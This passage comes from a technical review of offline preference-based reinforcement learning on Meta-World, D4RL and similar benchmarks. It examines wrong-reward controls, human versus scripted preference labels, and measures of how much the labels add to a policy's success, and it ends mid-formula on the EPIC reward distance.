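Choi and colleagues compared reward-learning methods on the eight replay datasets, with IQL as the offline algorithm. Each success rate below is a mean over the last five policies from each of six runs. The zero column repeats the result of the wrong-reward check.

| Task | Zero reward | Plain network | Transformer | OPRL | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 12.1 | 9.6 | 22.9 | 12.1 | 67.2 |
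| box-close | 0.5 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 51.5 |
| dial-turn | 16.1 | 50.2 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 79.1 |
| sweep | 0.2 | 79.8 | 43.1 | 94.1 | 77.5 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 79.1 |
| sweep-into | 24.7 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 49.1 |
| drawer-open | 25.7 | 98.1 | 88.7 | 94.1 | 99.4 |
| lever-pull | 1.3 | 50.5 | 82.4 | 54.7 | 95.7 |
| Average | 10.3 | 40.4 | 40.9 | 42.5 | 74.8 |

The transformer and the plain network have nearly the same average, although the transformer is well ahead on lever-pull, dial-turn and button-press-topdown and well behind on sweep. With 1,000 labels, the plain network's average rises to 43.8 and the transformer's falls to 38.7. The transformer therefore has no general advantage on data where IQL clearly needs a reward.

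Some failures would be hard to see without the zero-reward column. On sweep-into, IQL succeeds as often with zero reward as the plain network does, so the plain network's 24.8 per cent success rate is not evidence of partial learning. The plain network also fails to beat the zero reward on both button tasks, and the transformer fails to beat it on box-close, sweep-into and the button task with a wall. Hejna and Sadigh's method, which learns without a separate reward model, averages 23.8 over the eight tasks, and its score of 19.0 on drawer-open is below the zero reward's.

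LiRE has by far the best average, and on the button task with a wall it scores 79.1, against 56.3 with the true reward. On the medium-expert data, it leads on hammer with 50.2, against 5.7 for the plain network. On box-close, it scores 25.3, below the 41.0 of DPPO, which trains a policy directly from predicted preferences.

### How long the reward model trains

LiRE's lead combines the effects of the ranked lists, the linear formula and the length of training. Choi and colleagues trained most reward models for 300 epochs, or passes through the labelled pairs. In an appendix, they repeated some runs for 5,000 epochs. The table gives averages over the eight tasks.

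| Reward training | Separate pairs, exponential | Separate pairs, linear | Ranked lists, exponential | Ranked lists, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 epochs | 40.4 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 74.8 |
| 5,000 epochs | 56.7 | not reported | 74.6 | 81.0 |

With longer training, the plain network's score rises from 9.6 to 32.9 on button-press-topdown, from 10.3 to 31.8 on box-close and from 50.5 to 75.9 on lever-pull. Its average rises by 16 points with the same labels, whereas doubling the labels to 1,000 had raised it by only three. Undertraining therefore caused much of the plain network's poor performance in the main comparison. The longer runs did not include the transformer, so how it compares with a fully trained plain network on this data is unknown.

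The linear formula also loses most of its advantage. With ranked lists, it leads the exponential formula by 29 points after 300 epochs and by six after 5,000. Part of its early benefit may have been that it separates rewards sooner. (The linear scores for the two button tasks after 5,000 epochs have the same mean and the same standard deviation, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

Comparing the methods at equal epochs favours the ranked lists, because they contain more pairs and so get more updates per epoch. Choi and colleagues used batches of 512 pairs. If an epoch covers every pair once, 500 separate pairs fit in one batch, so 300 epochs are 300 updates. LiRE's roughly 5,600 pairs need about 11 batches, so 300 epochs are about 3,300 updates. With the exponential formula, the plain network scores 56.7 after 5,000 updates, and the ranked lists score 45.9 after about 3,300. The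 lists still lead by 18 points when both train for 5,000 epochs, and the plain network may have learned all it can from its pairs by then. But no published run gives both the same number of updates, so the gain can't be attributed to ranking as precisely as the table suggests.

Choi and colleagues also report two different scores for the same baseline on lever-pull. OPRL with the exponential formula scores 54.7 in the main comparison and 96.0 in an appendix table, and they do not explain the difference.

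### Why wrong rewards worked on other Meta-World data

In Li and colleagues' Meta-World experiments, IQL averaged 70 per cent success with a zero reward and 69 per cent with the true one. On Choi and colleagues' replay data, it averaged 10 per cent with a zero reward and 86 per cent with the true one. Both groups used the same simulated arm, but not the same set of tasks.

Most of the difference in the zero-reward scores must come from the recordings. With a zero reward, IQL amounts to behaviour cloning, so its score depends on how often the recorded behaviour succeeds. Li and colleagues recorded a scripted policy that solves the task, so copying it usually works. Choi and colleagues recorded a learner from its first attempts onwards, so their data mixes failures with successes, and a policy that copies it rarely finishes the task.

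The stopping rule matters more for the other wrong rewards. Li and colleagues ended each run once it succeeded, which helped a pessimistic algorithm tell success from failure. Choi and colleagues describe no such change to the environment. With a reversed reward, IQL still succeeded 56 per cent of the time on Li and colleagues' data but almost never on the replay data, which contains plenty of bad behaviour that a reversed reward scores highly.

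Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a third kind of Meta-World dataset for *OPRIDE*, with only 5 per cent noisy scripted behaviour. They describe Li and colleagues' data as 100 per cent noisy scripted behaviour. Li and colleagues had found that training on wrong rewards can also work well, so Yang, Hu and colleagues ran the same three wrong-reward controls. Their method beat these controls on most tasks, which they attribute to the harder data. The table combines the control results with their results for preference methods that had ten labels per task. The scores are normalised returns, so they can exceed 100, and a policy can earn part of the return without completing the task.

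| Task | Zero | Random | Reversed | OPRL | Transformer | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 78.5 |

Reducing the share of scripted data did not make every task sensitive to the reward. On sweep, OPRIDE's score clearly depends on the labels, but it is less than two points above the zero reward on push and less than two points above the reversed reward on soccer. Of three further tasks with controls, coffee-push has a large gap (59.4 for OPRIDE against at most 7.6 for a wrong reward), while hammer has a gap of only four points.

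The controls also change how to interpret the baselines' scores. On push, OPRL and the transformer both did much worse than a zero reward. Ten labels can produce a reward that leads IQL away from useful behaviour it would otherwise have copied. OPRIDE beat the transformer on push by more than 40 points, but a method that discarded all ten labels would have beaten the transformer by nearly as much. In a table without the controls, OPRIDE's lead would look like a large gain from better use of the labels.

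Whether a task needs a reward thus depends on both the recordings and the algorithm. Knowing that the task comes from Meta-World or D4RL is not enough to tell, and neither is a check with a different algorithm.

### What newer papers test on

OPRIDE chooses its comparisons differently from OPRL. It trains a value function for each of several reward models and looks for two segments, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, that maximise

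$$\big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\big|.$$

If model $i$ values the segments at 10 and 4 while model $j$ values them at 6 and 7, the expression equals $|4-(-3)|=7$, and the two models disagree about which segment is better. The aim is to resolve disagreements that could change the policy, rather than to improve the reward everywhere. OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor for steps whose estimated values vary most between models, so uncertain future rewards count for less.

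Yang, Hu and colleagues tested these parts separately. On sweep, a zero reward scored 29.0. The lower discount scored 28.7 with randomly chosen pairs, 18.2 with OPRL's disagreement rule and 78.5 with OPRIDE's own choice of pairs, so only the last beat the zero reward. Across the seven tasks in this test, OPRL's rule beat random pairs on three and lost on four, which is further reason to doubt that it is generally the better way to choose which pairs to label.

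*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Kang and Oh, introduced the algorithm APPO with results on Choi and colleagues' eight replay datasets. At 500 labels, APPO averages 53.9, and a plain network that Kang and Oh trained themselves averages 49.2. They copied the transformer's scores from Choi and colleagues' table but left out LiRE, which averages 74.8 in the same table. LiRE chooses which pairs to compare, while APPO learned from random pairs, so the two methods differ in how they collect labels as well as in how they use them.

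The scores behind the averages vary widely by task. APPO scores 64.3 on the button task with a wall, where the plain network scores 0.3, but only 26.8 on sweep, where the plain network scores 87.0. Doubling the labels raises APPO's average by only two points, to 56.1, and lowers its score on sweep to 17.4. Kang and Oh's implementation of the plain network averages nine points more than Choi and colleagues' with the same number of labels on the same recordings. That gap is larger than APPO's lead over the plain network.

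Kang and Oh describe the data as impossible to learn from with random or constant rewards. Choi and colleagues showed this for IQL, but APPO trains its policy differently, against an adversary, as ATAC does. On sweep-into, APPO scores 24.1, almost exactly what IQL gets from a zero reward, but APPO's own zero-reward score could be higher or lower. The claim that APPO beats the true reward on dial-turn, by 81.0 to 75.4, has the same problem, because the 75.4 comes from IQL and the difference could be due to the policy algorithm. Running APPO once with the true reward and once with a constant reward would provide both missing baselines.

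Among 2026 papers, OPRIDE and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* include wrong-reward controls, while PrefMoE reports new scores on D4RL and Meta-World without any. Yang, Hsu and colleagues evaluate their method on DMControl, Meta-World and Adroit, a simulated hand. On two DMControl tasks, running and flipping with a two-legged walker, they compare policies chosen with the true reward and with a reward learned from preferences. The learned reward gave much lower returns, so errors in the reward matter on these tasks.

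Their method needs a different control from IQL's because it uses a vector $z$ to select one policy from a family trained in advance. When a reward function is available, $z$ is the average of learned state-action features, each multiplied by its reward. A reward of zero makes $z$ zero, which gives every action the same value and so selects no behaviour. Testing with random rewards, or with a random $z$, would show how well a policy from the family performs when it is chosen without labels.

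## Studies with human labels

A scripted teacher labels every pair of clips using the same formula that later scores the policy. Human labelers may care about things the formula leaves out, and they may disagree with each other. The main offline studies with human labels are small, except for one that paid crowdworkers.

| Study | Judges | Labels | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The authors | 100 to 1,000 per dataset | True reward or success rate, plus one blind comparison |
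| Shin and colleagues | Six participants | 100 each, of which a run used 15 | True reward in one maze, pictures in another |
| Choi and colleagues | One author | 200 per collection method | Success rate on one task |
| Yuan, Hao and colleagues | About 100 paid workers | 2,000 per task | True reward, game score or success rate |

### Disagreement between people and the script

Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with scripted ones and found high disagreement on every task. In one AntMaze pair, the scripted label did not account for an ant walking in the wrong direction. In another, the script rated the ant closer to the goal as better, although that ant had flipped over. In a walker2d pair, the scripted label did not account for a fall.

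Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions. The judges had to mark down a walker that slipped or used only one leg, even if it had travelled further, and the true reward has no term for slipping or for using one leg. The judges could also declare a tie, while the script always picked the larger sum, so some disagreements may be cases where the judges called a tie and the rewards differed only slightly.

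The AntMaze script is harder to interpret. According to the paper, the reward in that task is zero everywhere except close to the goal, so two clips that both stop short of that area have the same total reward, and a script using it could not rank the closer ant higher. The script presumably used some measure of distance instead, but the paper does not define it, and the agreement rate depends on which measure was used.

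Switching from scripted to human labels had no consistent effect on the policies' scores. On antmaze-large-play, the transformer scored 42.4 with human labels and 23.1 with scripted ones. On antmaze-large-diverse, which has the same maze layout and number of labels, the order was reversed, with 19.6 for human labels and 44.5 for scripted ones.

The reported labelling times also contain an error. Kim and colleagues say that every dataset took at most ten minutes to label, except the large mazes and the medium-expert locomotion data, which took one to two hours. But the medium-replay sets had 500 pairs of three-second clips, which take 25 minutes to watch even side by side, and the medium-expert sets had only 100 pairs.

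### Scoring by a reward the judges did not use

Kim and colleagues scored the locomotion policies with the true reward, even though the human labels they had collected often contradicted it. They justify this by saying that the judges were experts in robotics and reinforcement learning. But expertise does not remove the problem, because the judges were following different criteria.

Suppose a hopper can move with either of two gaits, and the judges prefer the steadier one, which is slower and earns 0.3 less reward per step. Over a full run of 1,000 steps, the steadier gait earns 300 less, which is about 9 points on D4RL's normalised scale. (The 0.3 is invented, but the conversion uses hopper's actual range.) A method that learned the judges' preference exactly would score about 9 points below one that ignored it and produced the faster gait. Many published differences between reward models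 are smaller than that.

This scoring also favours scripted labels over human ones. Yuan, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they still evaluate with predefined rewards, which real applications may not have, and list better measures of human intent as future work.

### A blind comparison of final policies

One alternative is to ask people which finished policy they prefer. Kim and colleagues did this on the four AntMaze datasets, again acting as judges themselves. They compared pairs of runs from policies trained with different reward models, without knowing which model was used for each. Over 40 trials, they preferred policies trained with the transformer reward model to those trained with the plain network or the LSTM.

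The judges skipped a pair if both ants failed equally. On antmaze-large-diverse, the transformer's policy reached the goal in about 20 per cent of runs and the plain network's in about 6 per cent. If the runs are independent, neither ant reaches the goal in about three-quarters of the pairs comparing these two. The LSTM's policy never reached the goal, so in its pairs with the transformer, only the transformer's ant ever did. The comparison therefore largely repeats the benchmark's success rate.

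Kim and colleagues did not run the comparison on hopper or walker2d, where it would have been more informative. The judges on those tasks cared about gait, which the true reward does not measure, so people might have preferred a policy with a lower score.

### Six participants in a maze

Shin and colleagues recruited six people to teach an agent where to move the ball in Maze2D's medium maze. Each person labelled 100 randomly drawn pairs. Retraining several reward models between questions would have been too slow, so the method selected its 15 pairs afterwards from those already labelled.

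With the labels of all six people pooled, AWR scored 122.6, against 134.6 with the true reward. The lowest of the 30 scores for individual participants, across five ways of choosing pairs, was 93.7. Earlier runs in the same maze with zero rewards and with average rewards both scored below 35, so these results show more clearly than most that the labels mattered, whoever gave them.

Human labels also worked as well as scripted ones. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, the pooled result with human labels is 87, compared with 86 for 15 chosen scripted labels. This is unsurprising because the true reward in this task depends only on distance to the goal, and a person can see which ball is closer.

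The pilot doesn't support choosing pairs by disagreement. Shin and colleagues say that this method performed best, but randomly chosen pairs scored 122.5 on the pooled labels. With one person's labels at a time, random pairs averaged slightly higher, about 120 to 118. The researchers suggest that a pool of 100 pairs is too small for the choice to matter much. When a script supplied the labels, the method could search the whole dataset.

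### One author's labels for LiRE

Choi and colleagues tested their ranked lists on a task in which a robot arm presses a button from above. One author gave 200 labels for each of three ways of collecting them: separate pairs, LiRE, and SeqRank, a 2023 method by Hwang and colleagues that compares each new segment with the previous one and so produces many short rankings. The table gives success rates in per cent.

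| Formula for preferences | Separate pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 38.0 | 40.9 | 78.3 |
| Linear | 43.3 | 74.1 | 90.7 |

LiRE's lead is large and shows that a person can give the kind of answers its sorting procedure needs. But the judge was a LiRE author who labelled the same task three times. Practice could have improved the later labels, and the paper does not report the order of the labelling.

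These scores cannot be compared with the scores from scripted labels on the task of the same name, because Choi and colleagues made new recordings for the human test. On the earlier recordings, LiRE with 200 scripted labels succeeded 36.6 per cent of the time, and the plain network with 500 succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time. Human labels may look several times more useful than scripted ones only because the new recordings are easier. The paper also reports no wrong-reward runs on the new recordings, so it is unclear how much of the plain network's 38.0 per cent comes from its labels.

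### Quality checks on crowd labels

Yuan, Hao and colleagues collected labels for 30 datasets on their platform, Uni-RLHF. The workers were aged 18 to 45 and came from many professions. They received written criteria for each task as well as worked examples, and those labelling Atari games also had to play for at least ten minutes. Almost all the datasets have 2,000 comparisons. The clips are 200 steps long for locomotion and AntMaze, 50 for Adroit and driving, and 40 for Atari.

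The researchers tested the quality checks by labelling 300 samples from a left-turn driving task themselves and comparing their answers with the crowd's. Accuracy rose when workers saw the examples, and rose again when the researchers filtered out workers whose answers too often differed from a set of expert answers. Final agreement was 98 per cent.

The filter selects for agreement with the experts, which accounts for part of that figure. The driving criteria are also unusually explicit. A car that reaches the finish beats one that does not, and ties go to the faster car. Judging whether a robot "walks abnormally" is more subjective, and the paper gives no agreement figure for locomotion.

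### Crowd labels against scripted labels

Yuan, Hao and colleagues trained the same reward models on crowd labels and on scripted labels for D4RL. Each entry gives the average score with scripted labels, then with crowd labels, rounded to whole points.

| Algorithm and reward model | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, plain network | 74 / 73 | 59 / 56 | 53 / 49 |
| IQL, transformer | 70 / 69 | 58 / 56 | 55 / 54 |
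| CQL, plain network | 51 / 50 | 29 / 37 | 42 / 40 |
| CQL, transformer | 52 / 56 | 46 / 50 | 42 / 42 |
| TD3+BC, plain network | 75 / 52 | 28 / 24 | 3 / 2 |
| TD3+BC, transformer | 63 / 72 | 22 / 25 | 5 / 6 |

They conclude that crowd labels are competitive with scripted ones in most environments. The averages support this for IQL, but the scores could also be similar because neither set of labels mattered. On walker2d-medium-expert, IQL scores between 109 and 110 with either kind of label and either reward model, only a few points more than it scores with zero reward.

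The large differences between scripted and crowd labels depend on the rest of the pipeline. With TD3+BC and the plain network, crowd labels lower the locomotion score by 23 points, but with the transformer they raise it by 8. On walker2d-medium, TD3+BC with the plain network scores 86.0 with scripted labels and 26.3 with crowd labels. IQL with the same network scores 73.7 with scripted labels and 78.4 with crowd labels. The crowd labels were evidently good enough for IQL, so poor labels alone don't explain the drop with TD3+BC.

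The Adroit average includes three expert datasets that are missing from the paper's list of annotated data, so the source of their crowd labels is unclear. Without those three, IQL with the plain network averages 19.3 with scripted labels and 21.1 with crowd labels, which reverses the order in the table.

The researchers also compared ways of choosing 100 pairs for the crowd to label. On hopper-medium-replay, choosing pairs by disagreement scored 63.3 and choosing them at random scored 42.8. They report a similar gain in AntMaze, but two of the three AntMaze scores, including their standard deviations, are identical to results from the main experiments with 2,000 labels. One of those results comes from CQL, although this test used IQL, so at least one AntMaze entry is probably a copying error. That leaves hopper as the only usable comparison.

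### Games and driving

Yuan, Hao and colleagues used medium-quality recordings of five Atari games, arguing that expert recordings require only good imitation and no reward learning. Agents trained on crowd labels outscored those trained on scripted labels in all five games, but in three the difference was at most about two points, well within the spread between runs. In the other two, the crowd-label agents scored 33.5 against 3.0 on Breakout and about 11,300 against 8,200 on Qbert.

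The Breakout result is odd because the workers had to prefer the clip with more points, the same criterion the script uses. Clips of 40 steps last only two seconds, so the two clips in many pairs may have equal points. The workers could then judge by how well the paddle was following the ball, while the script compares only points. The paper does not test this explanation.

In the driving tasks, a policy succeeds if it reaches the goal, so it isn't scored by the hand-written reward that produced the scripted labels. That reward combines eight terms, including progress, collisions and lane choice. IQL succeeded in 71 per cent of drives when trained with crowd labels, 63 per cent with scripted labels and 70 per cent with the hand-written reward. On the left turn, it succeeded in 70 per cent of drives with crowd labels and 53 per cent with the hand-written reward.

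However, the recordings already contained many successful drives. For each task, 800 came from an agent that succeeded between 40 and 80 per cent of the time, and 200 from one that succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time. The combined success rate is therefore between 51 and 84 per cent, and nearly every trained policy's success rate falls within that range. Training with the reward set to zero would show whether copying the recordings does just as well, but Yuan, Hao and colleagues did not include such a run.

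### The same labels in newer papers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report results with human labels taken from earlier studies. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' labels for locomotion and Adroit's pen task, and An and colleagues' 2023 labels for Kitchen. Yang, Hsu and colleagues use 100 of those pen labels, 200 Meta-World labels from Choi and colleagues, and scripted labels for everything else. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses human labels for only one dataset, hopper-medium-replay.

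Sharing labels makes methods easier to compare, since each one learns from the same answers. But it also means the results are not independent evidence about people. If one early judge had an unusual idea of a good hop, that idea affects the results of every later paper that uses those labels. A method could also do well across several papers because it suits the way a few researchers judged.

### Behaviours that the recordings do not show

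A policy can run well on a locomotion benchmark by copying recordings of running. Copying is a much less likely explanation when a policy trained on human preferences performs the behaviour people preferred and no recording shows that behaviour from start to finish. The evidence is stronger still when the same recordings can be used to teach the opposite behaviour, as when Shin and colleagues trained a policy to spin a pole in each direction.

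The best-known example is the double backflip that Kim and colleagues taught a hopper with 300 labels, but the hopper learned online. It first explored for 10,000 steps, rewarded for varied behaviour. The judges then labelled 100 pairs of clips of its behaviour, the reward model and policy trained further, and the cycle repeated until there were 300 labels. Because the hopper kept generating new clips, it could try partial flips and get feedback on them, which a fixed dataset does not allow.

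A hopper trained with a plain network failed to learn the double backflip. This suggests that history helps, but Kim and colleagues show only frames and videos and do not report how many attempts each method had or how often it succeeded. Their transformer also had three layers, compared with one in the benchmark tests. Yuan, Hao and colleagues used 200 human labels to teach a walker repeated front flips. They also trained online and showed the results only in pictures and videos.

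The closest equivalent in offline learning is the pilot by Shin and colleagues. All six participants taught the ball to circle the open maze counter-clockwise, a behavior that no recording shows in full. Their success is a form of repetition that the flips lack, and it is stronger evidence of learning from labels than a walker2d score of 110.

The researchers did not quantify this result. They could have counted complete laps in each direction from many starting points, and done the same for policies trained with zero and random rewards. They could also have asked the participants for clockwise circuits. The pictures show that the ball can circle the maze, but not how reliably it does so or how often it would without the labels.

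Yuan, Hao and colleagues came closer to such a test with a two-legged walker. Workers compared clips on five qualities, including speed, torso height and how human the movement looked. The researchers then trained one policy offline that takes a target level for each quality as input. When they changed the targets during a run, the walker's speed and height changed too. Only the targets had changed, so they must have caused the difference. The policy had learned what the targets meant from the workers' labels.

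Five people then watched three clips made with low, medium and high targets for human-like movement, without knowing which was which. All five correctly identified the most human-like clip, and four identified the least. If they had guessed independently, the chance of all five picking the right clip as most human-like would have been 1 in 243. But there was only one clip at each level, so the test shows that people could tell those three clips apart, not that the policy reliably produces this difference.

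## Measuring how much the labels contribute

To measure what the labels add to a policy's score, an experimenter has to keep the recordings and the offline algorithm fixed and change only the reward. The experimenter needs to at least train with the learned reward, the true reward and several wrong rewards, tune each with the same effort, and publish the spread between runs.

### The share of the gap that the labels close

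These scores combine into a simple ratio. Let $S_{\text{learned}}$ and $S_{\text{true}}$ be the scores with the learned and the true reward, and let $S_{\text{wrong}}$ be the best score that any wrong reward achieves. Then

$$\text{share}=\frac{S_{\text{learned}}-S_{\text{wrong}}}{S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{wrong}}} .$$

The share is 0 per cent if the learned reward does no better than the best wrong reward, and 100 per cent if it does as well as the true reward. The degradation percentage and the positive-bias index don't use the learned reward, so they describe only the dataset and the algorithm.

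Choi and colleagues published all the scores needed to calculate the share for their eight Meta-World replay datasets, but did not calculate it. The percentages below come from applying the formula to their average success rates at 500 labels. The gap is the formula's denominator, in percentage points of success.

| Task | Gap | Plain network | Transformer | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 75.3 | −5% | 13% | 72% |
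| box-close | 92.9 | 11% | 0% | 55% |
| dial-turn | 59.3 | 58% | 89% | 106% |
| sweep | 97.9 | 81% | 44% | 79% |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 54.6 | −3% | −1% | 142% |
| sweep-into | 54.1 | 0% | −8% | 45% |
| drawer-open | 74.3 | 97% | 85% | 99% |
| lever-pull | 97.2 | 51% | 83% | 97% |

The plain network's average share is 36 per cent, but its shares on single tasks run from −5 to 97 per cent.

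The share also makes tasks with different units comparable. On humanoid-walk, a DMControl dataset, the return is 65.1 with random rewards, 104.1 with LiRE and 250.9 with the true reward. LiRE's share is therefore only 21 per cent, although its return is 41 per cent of the true reward's. On walker-walk, its share is 97 per cent.

LiRE's share of 142 per cent on the button task with a wall shows that IQL can score higher with a learned reward than with the true one. The scripted teacher computed the labels from the true reward, so they cannot contain information about the task that the true reward lacks. The learned reward is probably just easier for IQL to learn from, for instance because it has wider gaps between the best clips. A share can therefore reflect the form of the reward as well as the information in the labels.

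Noise makes these figures imprecise. On sweep-into, the standard deviation is 5.3 for the plain network and 7.3 for the zero reward. If these describe the spread across the six runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3.7 points, or about 7 percentage points of the share. The plain network's measured share is 0 per cent, but a small benefit or a small harm is still possible. LiRE's 142 per cent has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so its lead over the true reward is probably real. Taking the best of several wrong rewards also lowers the share slightly. If three wrong rewards all have a true average score of 20 and each measured average has a standard error of 3, the highest of the three will be 22.5 on average.

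The share is even less reliable when the gap between the zero-reward and true-reward scores is small. On walker2d-medium-expert, Li and colleagues' IQL scored 106.2 with a zero reward and 111.0 with the true one. Measured against that gap, Kim and colleagues' plain network (108.3) has a share of 44 per cent and their transformer (110.1) a share of 81 per cent. With Kim and colleagues' own true-reward score of 107.8, the shares become 131 and 244 per cent. On hopper-medium, ATAC scored higher with zero reward (94.0) than with the true one (84.8), so the denominator is negative. A score of 90 then gives a share of 43 per cent, and a worse score of 70 gives 261 per cent. When the gap is negative or within the noise, only the raw scores are informative.

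### Shuffled and flipped labels

A learned reward contains information about the task, but it also differs from a reward of zero in other ways. Its values vary smoothly from state to state, and the experimenter has usually rescaled them. If they are all positive, they may also favour staying upright, regardless of which behaviour the judge preferred.

A shuffled-label control preserves these features. The experimenter keeps the pairs of clips, randomly reassigns the preference labels among them, and trains the reward model and the policy as usual. If the policy scores as well as before, the labels did not produce the score. This control would be especially useful for Gao and colleagues' non-negative rewards on hopper and walker2d.

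Shuffled labels cannot replace the zero reward, however, because a network that fits random answers may steer the policy away from good recorded behaviour. Even genuine labels did this on the push task in the OPRIDE experiments. A method could therefore beat its own shuffled version by a wide margin and still do worse than copying the recorded behaviour.

In the nearest published test, Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30 per cent of the answers. At 30 per cent, seven out of ten decisive answers are still right. Each answer then carries about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for an answer that is always right, so a method with enough answers can still learn from them. If flipping barely lowers a method's score, the method may filter noise well or may never have needed the labels. For IQL on these datasets, the wrong-reward runs rule out the second explanation. On D4RL data where a zero reward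 does well, the same result would be much weaker evidence of robustness.

Raising the flip rate to 50 per cent would remove the information from the decisive answers, but not from the ties. Choi and colleagues turn a tie into a win for either side with a total probability equal to the flip rate, so half the ties would remain ties. Shuffling the labels removes the information in the ties as well.

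### Curves over the number of labels

Another approach is to vary the number of labels while keeping everything else the same. A score that rises steadily with more labels is good evidence that the labels matter. LiRE's average share over the eight tasks rises from 73 per cent at 200 labels to 87 per cent at 500 and 97 per cent at 1,000.

Results on single tasks are less consistent. On box-close, LiRE succeeds 60.3 per cent of the time with 200 labels, 51.5 per cent with 500 and 89.1 per cent with 1,000. Choi and colleagues write that 100 labels are enough for LiRE to beat the true reward on the button task with a wall, but their table for 200 labels gives a success rate of 53.3 per cent, below the true reward's 56.3. The standard deviation there is 24, so noise could explain the conflict.

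A flat curve can mean that a few labels are enough, as on drawer-open, where LiRE already solves the task with 200 labels. It can also mean that the method learns almost nothing, as on the button task with a wall, where the plain network succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time with 500 labels and 0.6 per cent with 1,000. Only the scores with wrong and true rewards distinguish these cases.

The same ambiguity affects claims of label efficiency. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports results on D4RL comparable to its baseline's with fewer preference labels. The method trains a model of the environment to generate new pairs of clips. The reward model then labels these pairs, and the method keeps only the labels on which an ensemble is confident and agrees. The result could come from better use of the preference labels or from datasets on which they hardly matter. On walker2d-medium-expert,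 for example, any two label budgets could look comparable. Including a result with zero labels would show which explanation applies.

### Better reward models with similar policies

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Bıyık, September 2026) tested whether reward models that predict preferences better also produce better policies, using 12 D4RL tasks covering locomotion, mazes and the Adroit pen. The reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on them performed similarly.

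Zhou and Bıyık compared five ways of estimating how uncertain a reward network is. Their method, PreferenceEKF, restricts the network's weights to 200 directions and uses a Kalman filter to update a probability distribution over them after each label. The other four were an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network), a Laplace approximation, and random sampling of the last layer's weights. Each method received 68 scripted labels on 50-step clips, 8 to start with and 60 more one at a time. Roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the labels were wrong.

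The measure of fit was the log-likelihood on 3,000 unseen pairs, which is the average logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual answer. A perfect, fully confident model scores 0 and a coin flip scores −0.69. PreferenceEKF's normalised area under the learning curve exceeded dropout's by 0.25, the Laplace method's by 0.21 and the ensemble's by 0.05. Its lead of 0.01 over last-layer sampling was within the noise. In a separate test with 100 networks per method, the final log-likelihoods were −0.255 for PreferenceEKF, −0.308 for the ensemble and −0.721 for dropout, which is worse than a coin flip.

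Zhou and Bıyık then trained IQL on the learned rewards, with five runs per task. Averaged over the tasks, all five methods led to similar returns, equal to or slightly below those from training on the true reward. The paper shows the policy scores only as curves, so one cannot calculate shares from published numbers.

The recordings may explain part of this result, since every reward model scores the same on a dataset that needs no reward. But Zhou and Bıyık's zero-reward runs scored below the learned rewards on most tasks, which suggests the recordings aren't the whole explanation. The averaging could also hide differences. Zhou and Bıyık call the pooled quantity the return and mention no normalisation. If these are raw returns, halfcheetah's scores in the thousands would outweigh any difference in the mazes, where scores are in the low hundreds.

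The reward models may also all have been good enough. Log-likelihood penalises overconfidence even when it doesn't affect the policy. Suppose a model gives its preferred clip a probability of 80 per cent on every pair and is right 80 per cent of the time. Its log-likelihood is −0.50. Tripling all its rewards leaves every ranking unchanged but raises the probability to 98.5 per cent, and the log-likelihood falls to −0.85. Zhou and Bıyık normalise the rewards before training IQL, so both versions would produce the same policy.

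Finally, how well a reward model fits the preference labels may be only weakly related to how well the resulting policy performs. A model can predict the labels for most recorded clips and still misjudge the few situations that determine whether a policy succeeds. Zhou and Bıyık favour this explanation and cite earlier work on language models and control tasks that found no consistent relation between the two. In Shin and colleagues' medium maze experiment, more accurate reward models led to worse policies, which gives this explanation some support.

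Further experiments could separate these explanations:

- Calculating the share for each task would show where the data needs a reward at all.
- Deliberately weakening the reward models, for example by cutting the labels from 68 to 30, 10 and 5, would show how much accuracy a policy needs. If the models were all good enough, scores should stay level at first and then drop.
- Testing the reward models on clips from the finished policies would show whether the better-fitting model is still better in the situations that the policies reach.

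### Accuracy, correlation and reward distances

Measuring a reward model directly avoids the influence of the offline algorithm. The simplest direct measure is held-out accuracy, the percentage of unseen comparisons that the model predicts correctly. It needs no true reward, so it works with human labels, and it easily detects a model that has learned nothing. But random pairs from a replay dataset often contain one competent clip and one very bad one. A model can get most of these pairs right and still be unable to rank the best clips, which matter most for the policy.

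If a true reward exists, one can also measure its correlation with the learned reward. Choi and colleagues did this for 25-step clips from box-close and found a higher correlation for reward models trained on ranked lists than for those trained on separate pairs. They used the same clips that the models had trained on, so the correlations measure fit to the training data and are weak evidence about the rest of the dataset.

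A high correlation can also hide an important failure. Suppose the true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learned reward equals the true reward up to 0.8 but stays at 0.8 for every better step. The best fifth of the steps then all get the same learned reward, yet the correlation between the learned and true rewards is 0.99.

Plain correlation can also be too strict, because rewards that differ only by a term of the form $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ favour the same policies. EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes such differences before comparing. It replaces each reward by

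$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

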